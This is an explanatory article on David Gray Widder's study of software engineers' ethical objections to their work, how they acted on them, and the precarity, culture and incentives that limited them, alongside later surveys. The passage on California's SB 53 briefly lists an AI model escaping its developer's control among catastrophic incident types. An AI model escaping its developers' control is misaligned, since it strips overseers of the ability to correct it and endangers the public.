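# David Gray Widder on software engineers' ethical concerns and their power to act

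## The study and the concerns engineers reported

David Gray Widder is a computer scientist who studies how people who build software, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), think about the harm their work makes possible. He earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Cornell Tech from 2023 to 2025, and became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin's School of Information in December 2025, according to the school's *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (2025). His faculty page, *David Widder*, also lists research at Intel Labs, Microsoft Research and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

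While he was a doctoral student, David Gray Widder worked with Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb to study what software engineers object to in their work and what happens when they object. Their paper, *It's about power* (2023), found that engineers readily noticed problems but often lacked the power to get them fixed. Dawn Nafus of Intel Labs, who appeared with Widder in the podcast episode *Developing Responsible AI with David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus*, did not co-author this paper but wrote others with him. These include one on deepfakes in 2022 and one in 2023 on the AI supply chain, the sequence of people and firms that supply data, models, code and products to one another.

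### Principles, checklists and model cards

By 2022 companies and researchers had produced many ethics interventions, meaning tools, checklists, sets of principles, courses and programs intended to make software development more ethical. Principles were the most general of these. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency came up in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in every document, and organizations that used the same word differed over what it meant, why it mattered and how to put it into practice.

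Checklists were an attempt to turn such words into tasks. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in interviews and then in workshops, to write a fairness checklist. The *AI Fairness Checklist* covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to its upkeep after launch. Some items are technical, such as choosing performance metrics and testing a prototype with varied users. But at the first stage, a team should also consider who will gain and who will lose power through the system, and whether the system should exist. If the team cannot remove a harm, it should write down why and consider aborting development.

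At least one well-known checklist raised questions that went beyond the code, but the people filling it in may not have the power to abort anything. Madaio and colleagues found that fairness work in companies often depended on a few committed individuals, and that an organization's culture could undo their efforts. They thought a checklist could give those individuals more influence, but only if it fitted how their team already worked and the organization supported it.

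In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained AI model should publish a model card, a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, test results and limits. Their template has nine sections and asks for results broken down by group, such as age and gender. One example card, for a smile detector, lists uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs or describing pictures to blind people. It rules out emotion detection because the people who labeled the training images had judged only how a face looked. In testing, when the detector classed someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

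A card of this kind depends on its writer's honesty, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged, and later practice has been uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% included the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs, but over 80% contained nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety sections that often give only a general warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of the tests behind it or the failures developers saw.

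In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) reviewed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that their designers mostly treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, even when those designers called for wider participation. Few of the toolkits offered guidance on how to deal with power inside an organization.

### Why the authors asked an open question

When researchers ask engineers how they handle fairness, the answers are mostly limited to fairness. Widder and colleagues thought that such studies inherited the narrowness of the principles, which focus on how a system works rather than on what it is for and who is buying it. Widder had made the same argument to programmers in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), a post on the blog of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. He gave the example of a self-driving taxi that recognizes people in wheelchairs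 less accurately than people on foot. Better training data can fix that problem, but it can't answer the objection that the taxi will put already insecure drivers out of work, because that harm comes from the taxi doing what its makers intend.

Widder's explanation for the gap was that ethics principles usually reach engineers while they are building a system, long after someone higher up has decided to build it for a certain client. A company that also applied its principles to how its systems are used would have to restrict whom it sells to.

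Widder and colleagues imposed no definition of ethics, partly because many programmers work at smaller companies with no official ethics program, and research on how engineers apply corporate principles tends to miss them. Their survey opened by asking whether respondents had ever had ethical concerns about a software system they had been asked to contribute to. An ethical concern in this sense is the engineer's own judgment that the software is wrong or harmful. The researchers also did not limit the study to AI, although most of the engineers they later interviewed were building "smart" machines of some kind.

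### Who took part

The survey was open for 87 days between May and August 2022 and received 115 responses. The authors recruited respondents through Twitter, software engineering message boards, messaging channels about software ethics, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup. After the opening question, they asked respondents what the task was, what troubled them about it, what they did, how the matter ended, and what had made it easier or harder to act.

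Ninety respondents worked full-time, 15 worked part-time or as contractors, and 10 had no job at the time. They had been coding for 4 to 46 years, with an average of 17. Of the 108 who gave the size of their employer, 35 worked at firms with 1,000 people or more, 31 at firms with 100 to 999, 29 at firms with 10 to 99, and 13 at firms with fewer than 10. Eighty identified as male, 10 as female and 6 as nonbinary or nonconforming; 5 described their gender in their own words and 14 preferred not to answer. The respondents lived on six continents (five according to the abstract), but 68 were in North America and 34 in Europe, leaving 13 in the rest of the world.

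Twenty-one respondents volunteered for a follow-up interview by video or telephone, typically about 40 minutes long. Sixteen were men and one was a woman. They worked in government, the military, banking, insurance, construction, agriculture, humanitarian aid and other fields, and many were contractors. Only one worked for a Big Tech company at the time, and he did not talk about concerns there. Another described concerns from an earlier Big Tech job. The interviews are unusual evidence because the best-known disputes over technology ethics took place at companies such as Google and Microsoft, where colleagues had at least heard the arguments before.

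Widder and Zhen analyzed the survey answers with an open card sort, grouping similar answers and using the resulting groups as categories. For the interviews they used thematic analysis, reading the transcripts once to label recurring ideas, settling on a fixed set of labels, and then applying those labels in a second reading.

### What the concerns were about

Widder and colleagues counted how many respondents raised each kind of concern. The most common kinds are below, each with a task or system that a respondent described.

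| Kind of concern | Respondents | One instance |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 17 | Visual navigation for autonomous drones in places without GPS |
| Privacy | 14 | Collecting customers’ locations for a product that made no use of them |
| Advertising | 13 | Telling shoppers that an item was almost out of stock when it was not |
| Surveillance | 11 | Tracking how well grocery stockers stayed on task |
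| Environment | 4 | Monitoring for the livestock business, which the respondent thought highly damaging |
| Labor displacement | 3 | Software that could put people out of a job |
| Inequality | 3 | A system that, in the respondent’s view, could not work without discriminating |

Five respondents in the military group had worked on drone navigation, the most common system. Others had worked on training simulations for American soldiers, a software platform for defense contracts, or a tool that finds errors in jet engines. Most of the group feared that their work would help to injure or kill people, and several objected more broadly to the militaries that used it. The objection to the jet engine tool is about whom it serves, and it would apply even if the tool were well engineered. A question about fairness or transparency would probably not have brought out this kind of concern.

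In one of the privacy cases, a respondent's employer wanted to store what people typed into a sign-up form before they had submitted it. In another, the employer used information from social media profiles to help decide on loans. In advertising, respondents wrote about spam, ads they found degrading to women, and a computer vision system for sorting customers by demographic group, which one respondent considered inherently racist and sexist. Four of the surveillance cases involved monitoring employees, and respondents worried about overwork and unjust firings. A foreign government wanted one interviewee to design an intelligence-gathering platform.

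Only one or two people raised each of the other concerns, which included overcharging, addictive products, cryptocurrency schemes, political manipulation and software that disabled people could not use. A few respondents objected to how software was made, for example by using underpaid workers to label data.

Widder and colleagues explicitly said that their results could not show how common a concern was among software engineers, so the count of 17 out of 115 for military work does not mean that about 15% of all software engineers have concerns about it. Respondents chose whether to take part, and programmers with an experience to report had more reason to do so. Some of the recruitment channels also existed for people who already cared about software ethics. Later surveys drew on other samples, such as the 421 developers in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer*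 (2026) and the 129 students and recent graduates whom Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues asked about their job searches in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026).

The recruiting material may also have skewed responses toward military concerns. Widder's Stack Overflow post, which ended with a link to the survey, used the Google employees' protest against Project Maven as an example of workers resisting a harmful use. They objected because the project would help the US military target drone strikes. Someone who had just read that post might well think of drones first. Widder and his coauthors did not report how many respondents came through each channel, so we can't tell how much of the military count, if any, the post explains.

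Respondents also reported on themselves, often some time after the events. People tend to present their own conduct in a good light and to remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out. Managers and clients gave no accounts of their own. The survey and interviews were only in English, so engineers who work in other languages might raise different concerns.

The data are better evidence of the range of engineers' concerns. None of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues found in the 84 documents is specifically about military work or advertising, though both could fall under the avoidance of harm. Justice and fairness, which appears in 68 of the documents, corresponds most closely to the inequality category, which three respondents raised. That comparison is rough because concerns about bias also appeared in other categories, as with the demographic sorting system.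 Still, engineers who chose where to start often raised concerns that a fairness checklist would not have prompted.

### How much a concern calls into question

Two privacy concerns can differ greatly in what it would take to resolve them, so Widder and colleagues also described each concern's scope, meaning how much of the organization's goals it calls into question. A concern's scope could be a bug, a feature, a whole product, or the organization's reason for existing, though the boundaries between these four are not sharp.

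Engineers and their employers usually both want bugs fixed. One interviewee reported a safety problem in simulations of lifting cranes when a series of widely publicized crane accidents had made everyone nervous. His colleagues welcomed the report, investigated, and traced the problem to a data entry error. Some engineers saw this kind of work as the core of their ethics, because they believed that selling unreliable software misleads the people who depend on it. But one respondent complained that companies outside the technology industry would not pay to maintain code that more or less worked, and a consultant said that cost cutting kept him from doing acceptable work.

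Questioning a feature means questioning the manager or client who decided on it. One interviewee's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, and another's client insisted on rounding map coordinates in a way that would have denied some people insurance. Engineers can also be concerned about features that are missing. When a virtual reality developer suggested that her team follow the example of a well-known program that offered a range of skin colors and worked for people who could use only one hand, she was told that nobody had asked for it.

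Some engineers were concerned about the product as a whole. A contractor at a marketing consultancy was assigned to build a model to identify people likely to take on debts they could not sustain, so that the client could profit from lending to them at high interest. Making the model more accurate or testing it for bias would not have changed that purpose. Another interviewee came to suspect that the telecom software he was improving was used mainly for surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

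The broadest concerns were about the organization's purpose. An interviewee at a financial technology firm did not object to his own task, preventing fraud, but it bothered him that the firm made payday loans. He saw no point in raising it, because “you’re actually asking to shut down the business.” A consultant felt much the same about an employer whose clients included oil companies, firearms companies and British American Tobacco. Many of the concerns about military work were also of this kind, including that of an engineer who had become a Buddhist and decided that he should not work on weapons at all.

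The scope of a concern limits which remedies are possible. A change to the code can settle a concern about a bug or a feature, if someone with authority agrees to pay for it. It cannot settle a concern about a product whose normal use is harmful, much less one about a company that makes its money from that harm. Widder and colleagues reported that wider concerns were harder to resolve. They did not count how many concerns fell into each scope or how often each kind was resolved, so this finding rests on the engineers' accounts and on reasoning from the cases.

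An engineer may also misjudge the scope of a concern at first. One respondent reported that their company collected customers' locations for a product that didn't need them, and kept doing so because it was selling the data, which was worth a lot of money. Without knowing about the sales, an engineer could think the company would lose nothing by dropping the feature.

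## What engineers did about their concerns, and what came of it

Of the responses that Widder and colleagues describe, a technical fix requires the least from an employer, who still gets a working product. The interviewee who reported the fault in the crane simulations had his colleagues' support from the start. But when he proposed a change to an insurance system, he did not get permission to build it, and neither did a developer who wanted to limit the tracking of workers.

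### Changing the code

The interviewee who made the insurance proposal was working as a software consultant. The software used a property's GPS coordinates to help decide whether the property was eligible for insurance, and the client wanted the coordinates rounded down. Rounding could put a house near the edge of an eligible area on the wrong side of the boundary.

To take an invented example, suppose an insurer refuses flood cover to houses south of latitude 40.1252 degrees, and a house stands at 40.1257, about 55 meters north of that line. The house qualifies, but if the software rounds latitudes down to three decimal places, it places the house at 40.125, about 22 meters south of the line, and the insurer refuses cover. In the northern hemisphere, this kind of rounding can shift a house south by almost a thousandth of a degree, or about 111 meters.

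The engineer proposed that, besides yes and no, the software could answer "check further" when a property was right on the boundary. In the invented example, a rounded latitude of 40.125 could belong to any house between 40.125 and 40.126. The insurer's line runs through that strip, so someone would have to look up the house's exact position. The software could decide every other case immediately. For example, it could approve a house with a rounded latitude of 40.130, which must be north of the line.

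He had lost belongings in a flood himself and thought people needed this insurance. The client cut him off, said she didn't care, and told him to do as she had asked. His manager later reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he decided to quit.

The developer whose boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times got a more sympathetic hearing. Most workers installed the app on their personal phones, so it could have tracked them outside work. He suggested switching off tracking whenever a phone left a geofence, a virtual boundary around the work site. His manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the geofence, saying it was too much work. This developer also eventually resigned.

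The insurance client did not accept that there was a harm worth avoiding. In the tracking case, the developer's manager agreed that there was a problem but still would not pay to fix it. Better evidence of harm, such as a checklist or model card might supply, could conceivably have persuaded the client, but it's hard to see what it would have added for a manager who already agreed.

### Arguing in the employer's terms

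Some engineers tried to change what their organization wanted to build, usually by connecting their concern to something it already cared about, such as profit or the product's chances of success.

One machine learning researcher was working on facial identification, in which software works out who is in a picture. He could not think of a use for it he found acceptable, and expected it to end up at borders, in airports and in police stations. He raised bias and surveillance with his managers, but also argued that the team was understaffed and lacked the resources for identification. He suggested facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person and is easier to build, and the project changed direction.

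This is one of the clearest successes that Widder and colleagues report, and the engineer achieved it without a confrontation. But an argument based on short staffing stops working once the employer hires more people. The change reduced the risk of misuse but did not remove it. Someone with a database of photographs could still identify a stranger by using verification software to compare the stranger's face with each photograph in turn.

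Another interviewee had helped develop an application that matched people with jobs, and worried that nobody was vetting the employers properly. The interviewee told senior managers that they should either spend more money on investigating the problem or slow the project down, and quoted the organization's own code of ethics to them. Widder and colleagues describe this as an attempt to get the project shut down and report no success. The researcher had offered his managers an easier project, whereas this interviewee asked for more spending or a slowdown and could appeal only to the organization's stated values.

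An interviewee who had worked in payday lending thought success depended entirely on the organization and on an engineer's ability to win people over. Another suggested rising into leadership and changing things from there, but said anyone who did this would have to compromise their ideals quite heavily on the way up.

### Refusing the work

Many respondents refused the task, some without telling anyone. A respondent whose employer wanted a system for getting past spam filters deliberately built a poor one and put little effort into it. Another pretended to have finished a task. The interviewee who suspected his telecom software served the National Security Agency felt he had no power to change anything, because customers already had the product and he was only making minor upgrades. Widder and colleagues found that people who quietly reduced their effort had often given up on resolving the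 concern internally, and many were also looking for another job.

Engineers can secretly refuse work without permission or seniority, as long as their manager does not look closely. Hidden refusal may delay a harmful product or make it work less well. But the employer never learns that anyone objected, so it has no reason to reconsider the project and may conclude that the engineer is slow.

A handful of respondents openly asked for a different assignment. One of them said, “I didn’t kill the project, but I also didn’t contribute to it.” That respondent had seniority and many other projects to choose from, which a junior engineer at a firm with one product does not. One company made such requests easier with a policy that nobody had to work on software projects involving military use. Such a policy spares engineers from acting against their conscience, but the company can still do the military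 work with other staff.

Other engineers told their managers that they would rather lose their jobs than do what was asked. One worked on hospital software and believed a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he was not going to do the update. Management then reassessed whether the update was necessary.

The hospital engineer objected to the rollout of one update, which managers could postpone without giving up the product. This may have helped, but the insurance consultant's objection was also narrow, and his manager threatened to fire him. Another interviewee thought ultimatums sometimes work because leaders had not known how their staff felt, and that otherwise the result depends on how much leverage the person has or how many colleagues make the same threat.

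### Resigning

Engineers typically resigned only as a last resort. The insurance consultant and the developer of the tracking app left after their technical proposals failed. One respondent raised concerns with executives and started an employee ethics discussion group, then left after seeing no progress.

When engineers left over their concerns, the work often continued without them. One respondent gave up a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. The respondent later thought it would have been better to take the contract and do the job badly. Widder and colleagues also cite the data analysis company Palantir, which continued its software contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement even though its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that some of his favorite employees had left over it.

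In two cases, an engineer's departure may have stopped the project. The contractor assigned to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt had been the only person on the project with serious software skills. The others had struggled to deploy even the existing models, so the contractor could not imagine that they had ever deployed the new one. The developer who had proposed the geofence also heard that a client had canceled a project after he resigned from it. He said a resignation makes a consulting firm look incapable of managing the work, which makes the client nervous about continuing.

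These accounts suggest that a resignation is most disruptive when the project is already fragile and the person leaving is hard to replace. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The contractor was guessing about what happened afterwards, the developer had heard about the cancellation secondhand, and neither could know whether the project would have failed anyway. Engineers who have given up a job for their principles also have a reason to hope that it made a difference. Widder and colleagues left the question of when a resignation stops a project to future research, and pointed to existing work on volunteer-run software, where losing one or two crucial developers often seriously endangers a project.

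Many developers who regret their work stay in their jobs, at least for a while. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo analyzed a survey of developers, covered by IT Brew, in which over half said they had felt regret about the social impact of a project at the company where they still worked.

### Choosing employers in advance

An engineer can also try to avoid the conflict by choosing employers carefully. Widder and colleagues call this feet voting, and they distinguish it from resignation because the engineer plans ahead instead of reacting to an assignment. The most common form was refusing employment, which respondents did by turning down job offers, dropping out partway through interviews or ignoring job advertisements.

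Many engineers found it easier to avoid a job they objected to than to quit one. To do so, they needed some knowledge of what the employer did, which job advertisements don't always provide. One engineer, who had become a Buddhist and wanted to leave weapons work, began using job interviews to investigate companies. He asked about the project, the kind of product the company sold and the field it was in.

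Turning down or leaving a job also meant giving up money and interesting work. Asked whether anything had made it harder to turn a job down, one interviewee said, “Just the big bag of money.” Another participant loved game development but would not work for a company involved in gambling. Leaving a whole industry was even harder. A respondent who built war-fighting simulations found that this experience appealed mainly to other companies in the same business. The Buddhist engineer realized that he would probably end up on defense contracts again if he stayed in his area, and that he might have to move to another state.

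Widder had been more optimistic in May 2022, when he invited programmers to take the survey in a Stack Overflow post. He wrote that software engineers were in high demand, and that those with unmet concerns could find work elsewhere with little or no gap in employment or loss of pay. The insurance consultant had a similar view. He said that even in the financial crash of 2008, every developer he knew who lost a job had another within a week or two, and he thought this security gave developers a responsibility to be stubborn about ethics. General demand for programmers did not help the simulation developer much, though, because the employers most interested in that experience were the ones the developer wanted to avoid.

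Engineers who decline to apply to a company on ethical grounds put even less pressure on it than those who resign. The company can't tell from one missing application that someone objected to its business, and it loses nothing if another qualified person applies. The engineer avoids the work, but the employer would notice only if enough people stayed away to make hiring difficult.

### Turning to the law

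Very few participants tried to bring in an authority outside the company. One interviewee expected a client to bend the rules from the beginning, and asked for all the requirements and any other documents that would explain how to build the system. The interviewee planned to take these documents to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) but did not go through with it.

The interviewee from the payday lender thought that concerns about an entire business should go to legislators or the courts. But a court can act only if the company is breaking a law, and many of the concerns in the study were about products that were probably legal. For those, an engineer would have to persuade legislators to change the law, which is much slower.

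People who publish their own software can also use its license as a legal tool. One interviewee released agricultural software under a copyleft license, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. This can deter companies that want to keep their changes secret, but standard copyleft licenses do not forbid harmful uses. The interviewee also admitted they probably couldn't pay for a lawsuit if someone broke the terms. They compared choosing the license to voting, because both take two minutes and probably won't help, but matter a great deal if they do.

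Whistleblower law has changed since the study, though only for a small group. California already protected employees in any industry who report to a government agency or a superior what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, also protects some warnings about conduct that may be legal. This protection covers only employees who work for companies that train the largest AI models and are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk," meaning a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its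 developer's control.

Hardly any of the concerns in the study would meet that test. The definition leaves out risks from lawful federal government activity, which would exclude much of the American military work that troubled respondents. Contractors, who made up a large share of the interviewees, fall outside both the older protection and the new one, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, although a full-time contractor on a long engagement might argue in court that they are an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the United States had no single federal whistleblower law, and that protections for private-sector workers were generally tied to specific kinds of wrongdoing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, then still a proposal before Congress, would cover reports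 of substantial dangers even where no law had been broken.

### The psychological toll

Participants described anxiety, depression and isolation, and for some the distress began before they had raised their concerns. The insurance consultant, who quit more than one job over ethical concerns, was once so upset by what his employer wanted that he threw up in the parking lot before work. He called raising his concerns with the client “one of the most terrifying moments in my life.” The survey respondent who had pretended to complete the task was terrified of confronting an authority figure who was also the source of their income.

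A failed attempt could be worse. The contractor who worked on the debt model recalled spending several weeks in bed with serious depression, unwilling to leave the apartment and unable to face work emails. The insurance consultant became anxious, depressed and rather cynical after both his client and his manager dismissed his concerns, even though he was the interviewee most confident that a developer could always find another job. He tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that leaving would be easier if someone asked him to do something unethical.

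Colleagues could add to the strain. The Buddhist engineer felt like an outcast because he was the only person in his office with such a concern. A survey respondent did not want to judge colleagues or be judged by them, and feared that careless discussion of ethics could make a workplace hostile. A worry like that can keep people silent even when their colleagues share their view.

One interviewee used the employee directory and the company's internal website to find people who cared about the same things, and started reading and discussion groups on ethics. Finding that community made the interviewee feel “so much more grounded.” Widder and colleagues suspected that such isolation may be a particular problem outside technology companies. They had no comparison group of engineers at large technology firms and did not measure anyone's mental health, so the study can't show how common such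 distress is or how much of it came from the ethical concern alone.

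## What limited engineers' power to act

Widder and colleagues asked engineers what had made it easier or harder to act on their ethical concerns, and grouped the answers under precarity, workplace culture and organizational incentives. Engineers with the same objection to the same software could have very different chances of getting it resolved, depending on their savings, their manager and who paid their employer.

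### Precarity

Precarity is insecurity of income, employment or immigration status that makes losing a job dangerous. Respondents who had found it hard to act cited high prices, a family to support or simply "Money." The interviewee from the payday lender thought that people with dependents or a medical condition give ethics less weight because they can convince themselves they have no choice.

Engineers with more financial security had more freedom to act. One respondent was single and had little debt, and another had enough savings to drop a client. An interviewee had received life insurance money after their father died and no longer needed the paycheck. The insurance consultant who was sure that developers could always find work had parents who had promised to keep him from becoming homeless, which may partly explain his confidence.

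Some engineers could lose their right to stay in the United States along with their job. An H-1B visa lets a skilled foreign worker live there while working for an employer that sponsors them. The payday-lending interviewee said that Indians on these visas often have to find a new job very quickly or leave, so they take whatever is available. At the time of the survey, US regulations generally gave H-1B workers who lost their jobs up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. The period was shorter if their authorized stay ended sooner. This left little time to do what the Buddhist engineer did and screen employers on ethical grounds.

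Raising a concern could also hurt an engineer's chances of getting another job. The insurance consultant worried that former employers would give him bad recommendations. The interviewee who had quoted the organization's code of ethics over the job-matching application worked in humanitarian aid. A director told them that they couldn't be fired under their contract, but that “the aid sector is small” and their career in it was pretty much over. Widder and colleagues call this blacklisting, although the interviewee's account doesn't establish whether other organizations acted on the threat.

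### Workplace culture

Trust, respect and a common goal made it easier for some respondents to speak up. More respondents described cultures that made it harder, with managers who were hostile, authoritarian or passive-aggressive. One respondent said that an open-door policy made it easy to meet executives, but that higher-ups suggested ethics discussions were a waste of time.

The insurance consultant compared two of his consulting jobs. In one he sat in a cubicle in a building with thousands of other people and felt lonely. In the other he trusted his client and felt safe bringing up his concerns.

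But friendliness sometimes made objecting harder. A respondent worried about political manipulation wrote that "The boss was a friendly chap," and another mentioned the owners' attempts at bonding. The researcher who had steered his team away from facial identification found that working remotely helped, because he felt less connected to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. A good relationship may make an engineer less afraid of punishment but more reluctant to disappoint someone they like, so more approachable managers may not hear more objections.

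### Organizational incentives

Organizational incentives are what an employer is rewarded for, such as profit, client approval or donor funding. One interviewee recalled that a previous employer had sold user data to advertisers while it was scrambling for new revenue. He thought almost anyone would do something uncomfortable rather than close a business. The payday-lending interviewee said “ethics wins” were really about marketing and happened when the incentives aligned.

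Contractors and consultants have to please a client as well as an employer. The engineer who refused to install the hospital update also once resigned from a consulting project because someone asked him to do something illegal. He said that a consultant's dealings with a client strongly affect future contracts, which puts a lot of pressure on consultants to get along. This pressure may be one reason the insurance consultant's manager sided with the client when she refused his proposal. Widder and colleagues found the pressure especially strong at firms with shaky finances.

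Some participants thought concerns were easier to resolve in government agencies and nonprofits. The contractor who had worked on the debt model later moved into public service, where he said people pursued goods beyond profit. An engineer at a public university wanted to work in the public's interest because taxpayers funded the project. But another academic's concerns about research integrity came from the pressure to publish. The interviewee in humanitarian aid said one project aimed largely to keep refugees in the Middle East so that they would not affect people in Europe. That organization did not need to make a profit, but it had to satisfy its donors, whose interests could differ from the refugees'.

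### Harm as someone else's stage

An engineer may also recognize a harm but think that dealing with it is someone else's job. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2023), Widder and Nafus found this attitude throughout their interviews with 27 people who worked on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, and all but one were men, so the interviews can't show how common the attitude is.

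Widder and Nafus trace engineers' limited power to act largely to modularity, which means dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. In their example, a camera system detects people at the edge of a power plant. The system might begin as academic research and become a free pretrained model, which a firm then adapts to the plant's equipment. The researcher may never hear of the plant, and the firm may know little about how the model was trained.

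Participants at different stages tended to place responsibility elsewhere. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose buyer had used it to make gun barrels, and he didn't know how he could have stopped that. Another had assembled a machine translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and he thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased translations.

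Developers generally believed they had more control over harm as their work got closer to a specific use. Yet a technical lead at a company that made virtual reality services for defense clients was relieved that program managers dealt with the customers, which let him “turn a blind eye to certain social aspects.” In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compared this way of thinking to Nike's early response to criticism of sweatshops, when it disavowed the working conditions because a subcontractor handled production.

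Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, not making an excuse. Some of the lack of control is real, since someone who publishes a general tool can't supervise everyone who uses it. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, a study of an open-source project for making deepfakes (videos that replace one person's likeness with another's), Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven participants. The participants felt unable to control how the software was later used, even though the project publicly opposed nonconsensual pornography.

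In other cases, engineers lacked information or a say in decisions. One participant learned from an announcement that his company's leaders had canceled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with them but wished he could have been involved. Another wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose.

One engineer learned what her work would be used for because she inspected the training videos herself. A client had asked her team for "object tracking," but the videos showed garment workers whose shifts ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and she realized that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. If someone else had handled the data, she might not have known that she had a reason to object.

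In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) identified about 9,700 organizations in the supply chain from news articles, press releases and other public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. They mapped links between organizations and did not ask developers about responsibility, but a developer in a network this large might know little about who will use a component.

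### How the limits look in larger surveys

In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviewed earlier research and listed four common barriers to responsible AI: power to act, modularity, organizational culture and the perception that technology is neutral. A literature review can show that researchers keep describing the same barriers, but not how many developers face them. Widder and colleagues gave no counts for their three limits either.

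In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 people with experience in the software industry, including developers, data scientists, testers and project managers. They recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research studies, and paid them an average of 11 euros an hour. The last three rows below cover only people who had reported ethical issues in their employer's software.

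| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Their employer's software had ethical issues | 123 of 217 | 57% |
| Their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical | 68 of 181 | 38% |
| They felt that their opinions on ethical issues were valued | 75 of 123 | 61% |
| They could rarely or never intervene | 30 of 121 | 25% |
| Sharing their views with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the product | 31 of 116 | 27% |

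This picture is milder than the one from the 2022 survey and interviews, perhaps partly because of who took part. Olson and colleagues describe Widder's respondents as "ethics advocates," which is too narrow, because some had hidden their objections from their employers. Self-selection favored people with concerns, but the people in the last three rows of the table had also noticed ethical issues, so having a concern can't by itself explain why they felt more able to act.

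The kinds of concern probably matter more. Olson and colleagues gave respondents a list of ethical issues that included accessibility, accountability and transparency. When respondents described issues in their own words, they most often mentioned privacy, followed by accessibility problems such as poor color contrast and missing tests for screen readers. An employer can fix those accessibility problems without giving up a product, whereas many of the military concerns in the 2022 survey were about the employer's whole business. An engineer who can intervene also may not get the problem fixed.

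The survey supports the finding on incentives. Of the 22 respondents who said their employer put release deadlines first when developing new features, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations. So did 14 of the 25 who said satisfying investors came first. These groups are small, and most respondents said quality was their employer's top priority.

Olson and colleagues also report that marginalized groups felt more able to act. Women were more likely than men to feel that their opinions were valued, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their feedback influenced the product. This seems to contradict the idea that people with less security have less power, but race, nationality and country of residence overlapped so heavily in the sample that the survey can't separate their effects. The two largest groups were 62 white men from the Global North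 and 61 Black women from the Global South, and 72 respondents were South African. The apparent difference between Black and white respondents could therefore be a difference between workplaces in South Africa and those in Europe or North America.

Olson and colleagues suggest that country matters. They point to South African corporate governance, which gives weight to employees and communities as well as shareholders, and to Ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility. They did not measure the influence of either. Researchers would need to compare people who work in the same country, ideally in similar jobs, to find out whether race or gender makes a difference.

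In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2026) analyzed the survey of 421 developers that IT Brew covered. The respondents worked in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area, 60% of them at large technology firms, and answered by smartphone in mid-2024. Eighty-one percent said the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced the design or features of their products “a great deal” or “a fair amount.”

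The survey also asked what respondents would do in a hypothetical case where they felt pressure to "restrict certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work, for instance by creating a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. In response, 74% said they would still implement it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that job pressure, a sense of duty and the belief that someone else would do the work may explain why people would comply, but they can't say how much each one mattered. They also warn that the sample is not representative and that some people may have given the answer that made them look better, in which case the share who would comply in practice could be higher.

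### Pay, ethics and the job market

Students looking for their first job have less experience and usually less savings than the engineers in the 2022 survey. Abdalla and colleagues, including Widder, asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States to rank six factors in a job search, with 1 as the most important and space to add another factor. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31. Professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture followed, and ethical concerns came last of the six at 5.01. The averages were similar among the 90 final-year students and graduates, at 2.47 for pay and 5.09 for ethical concerns.

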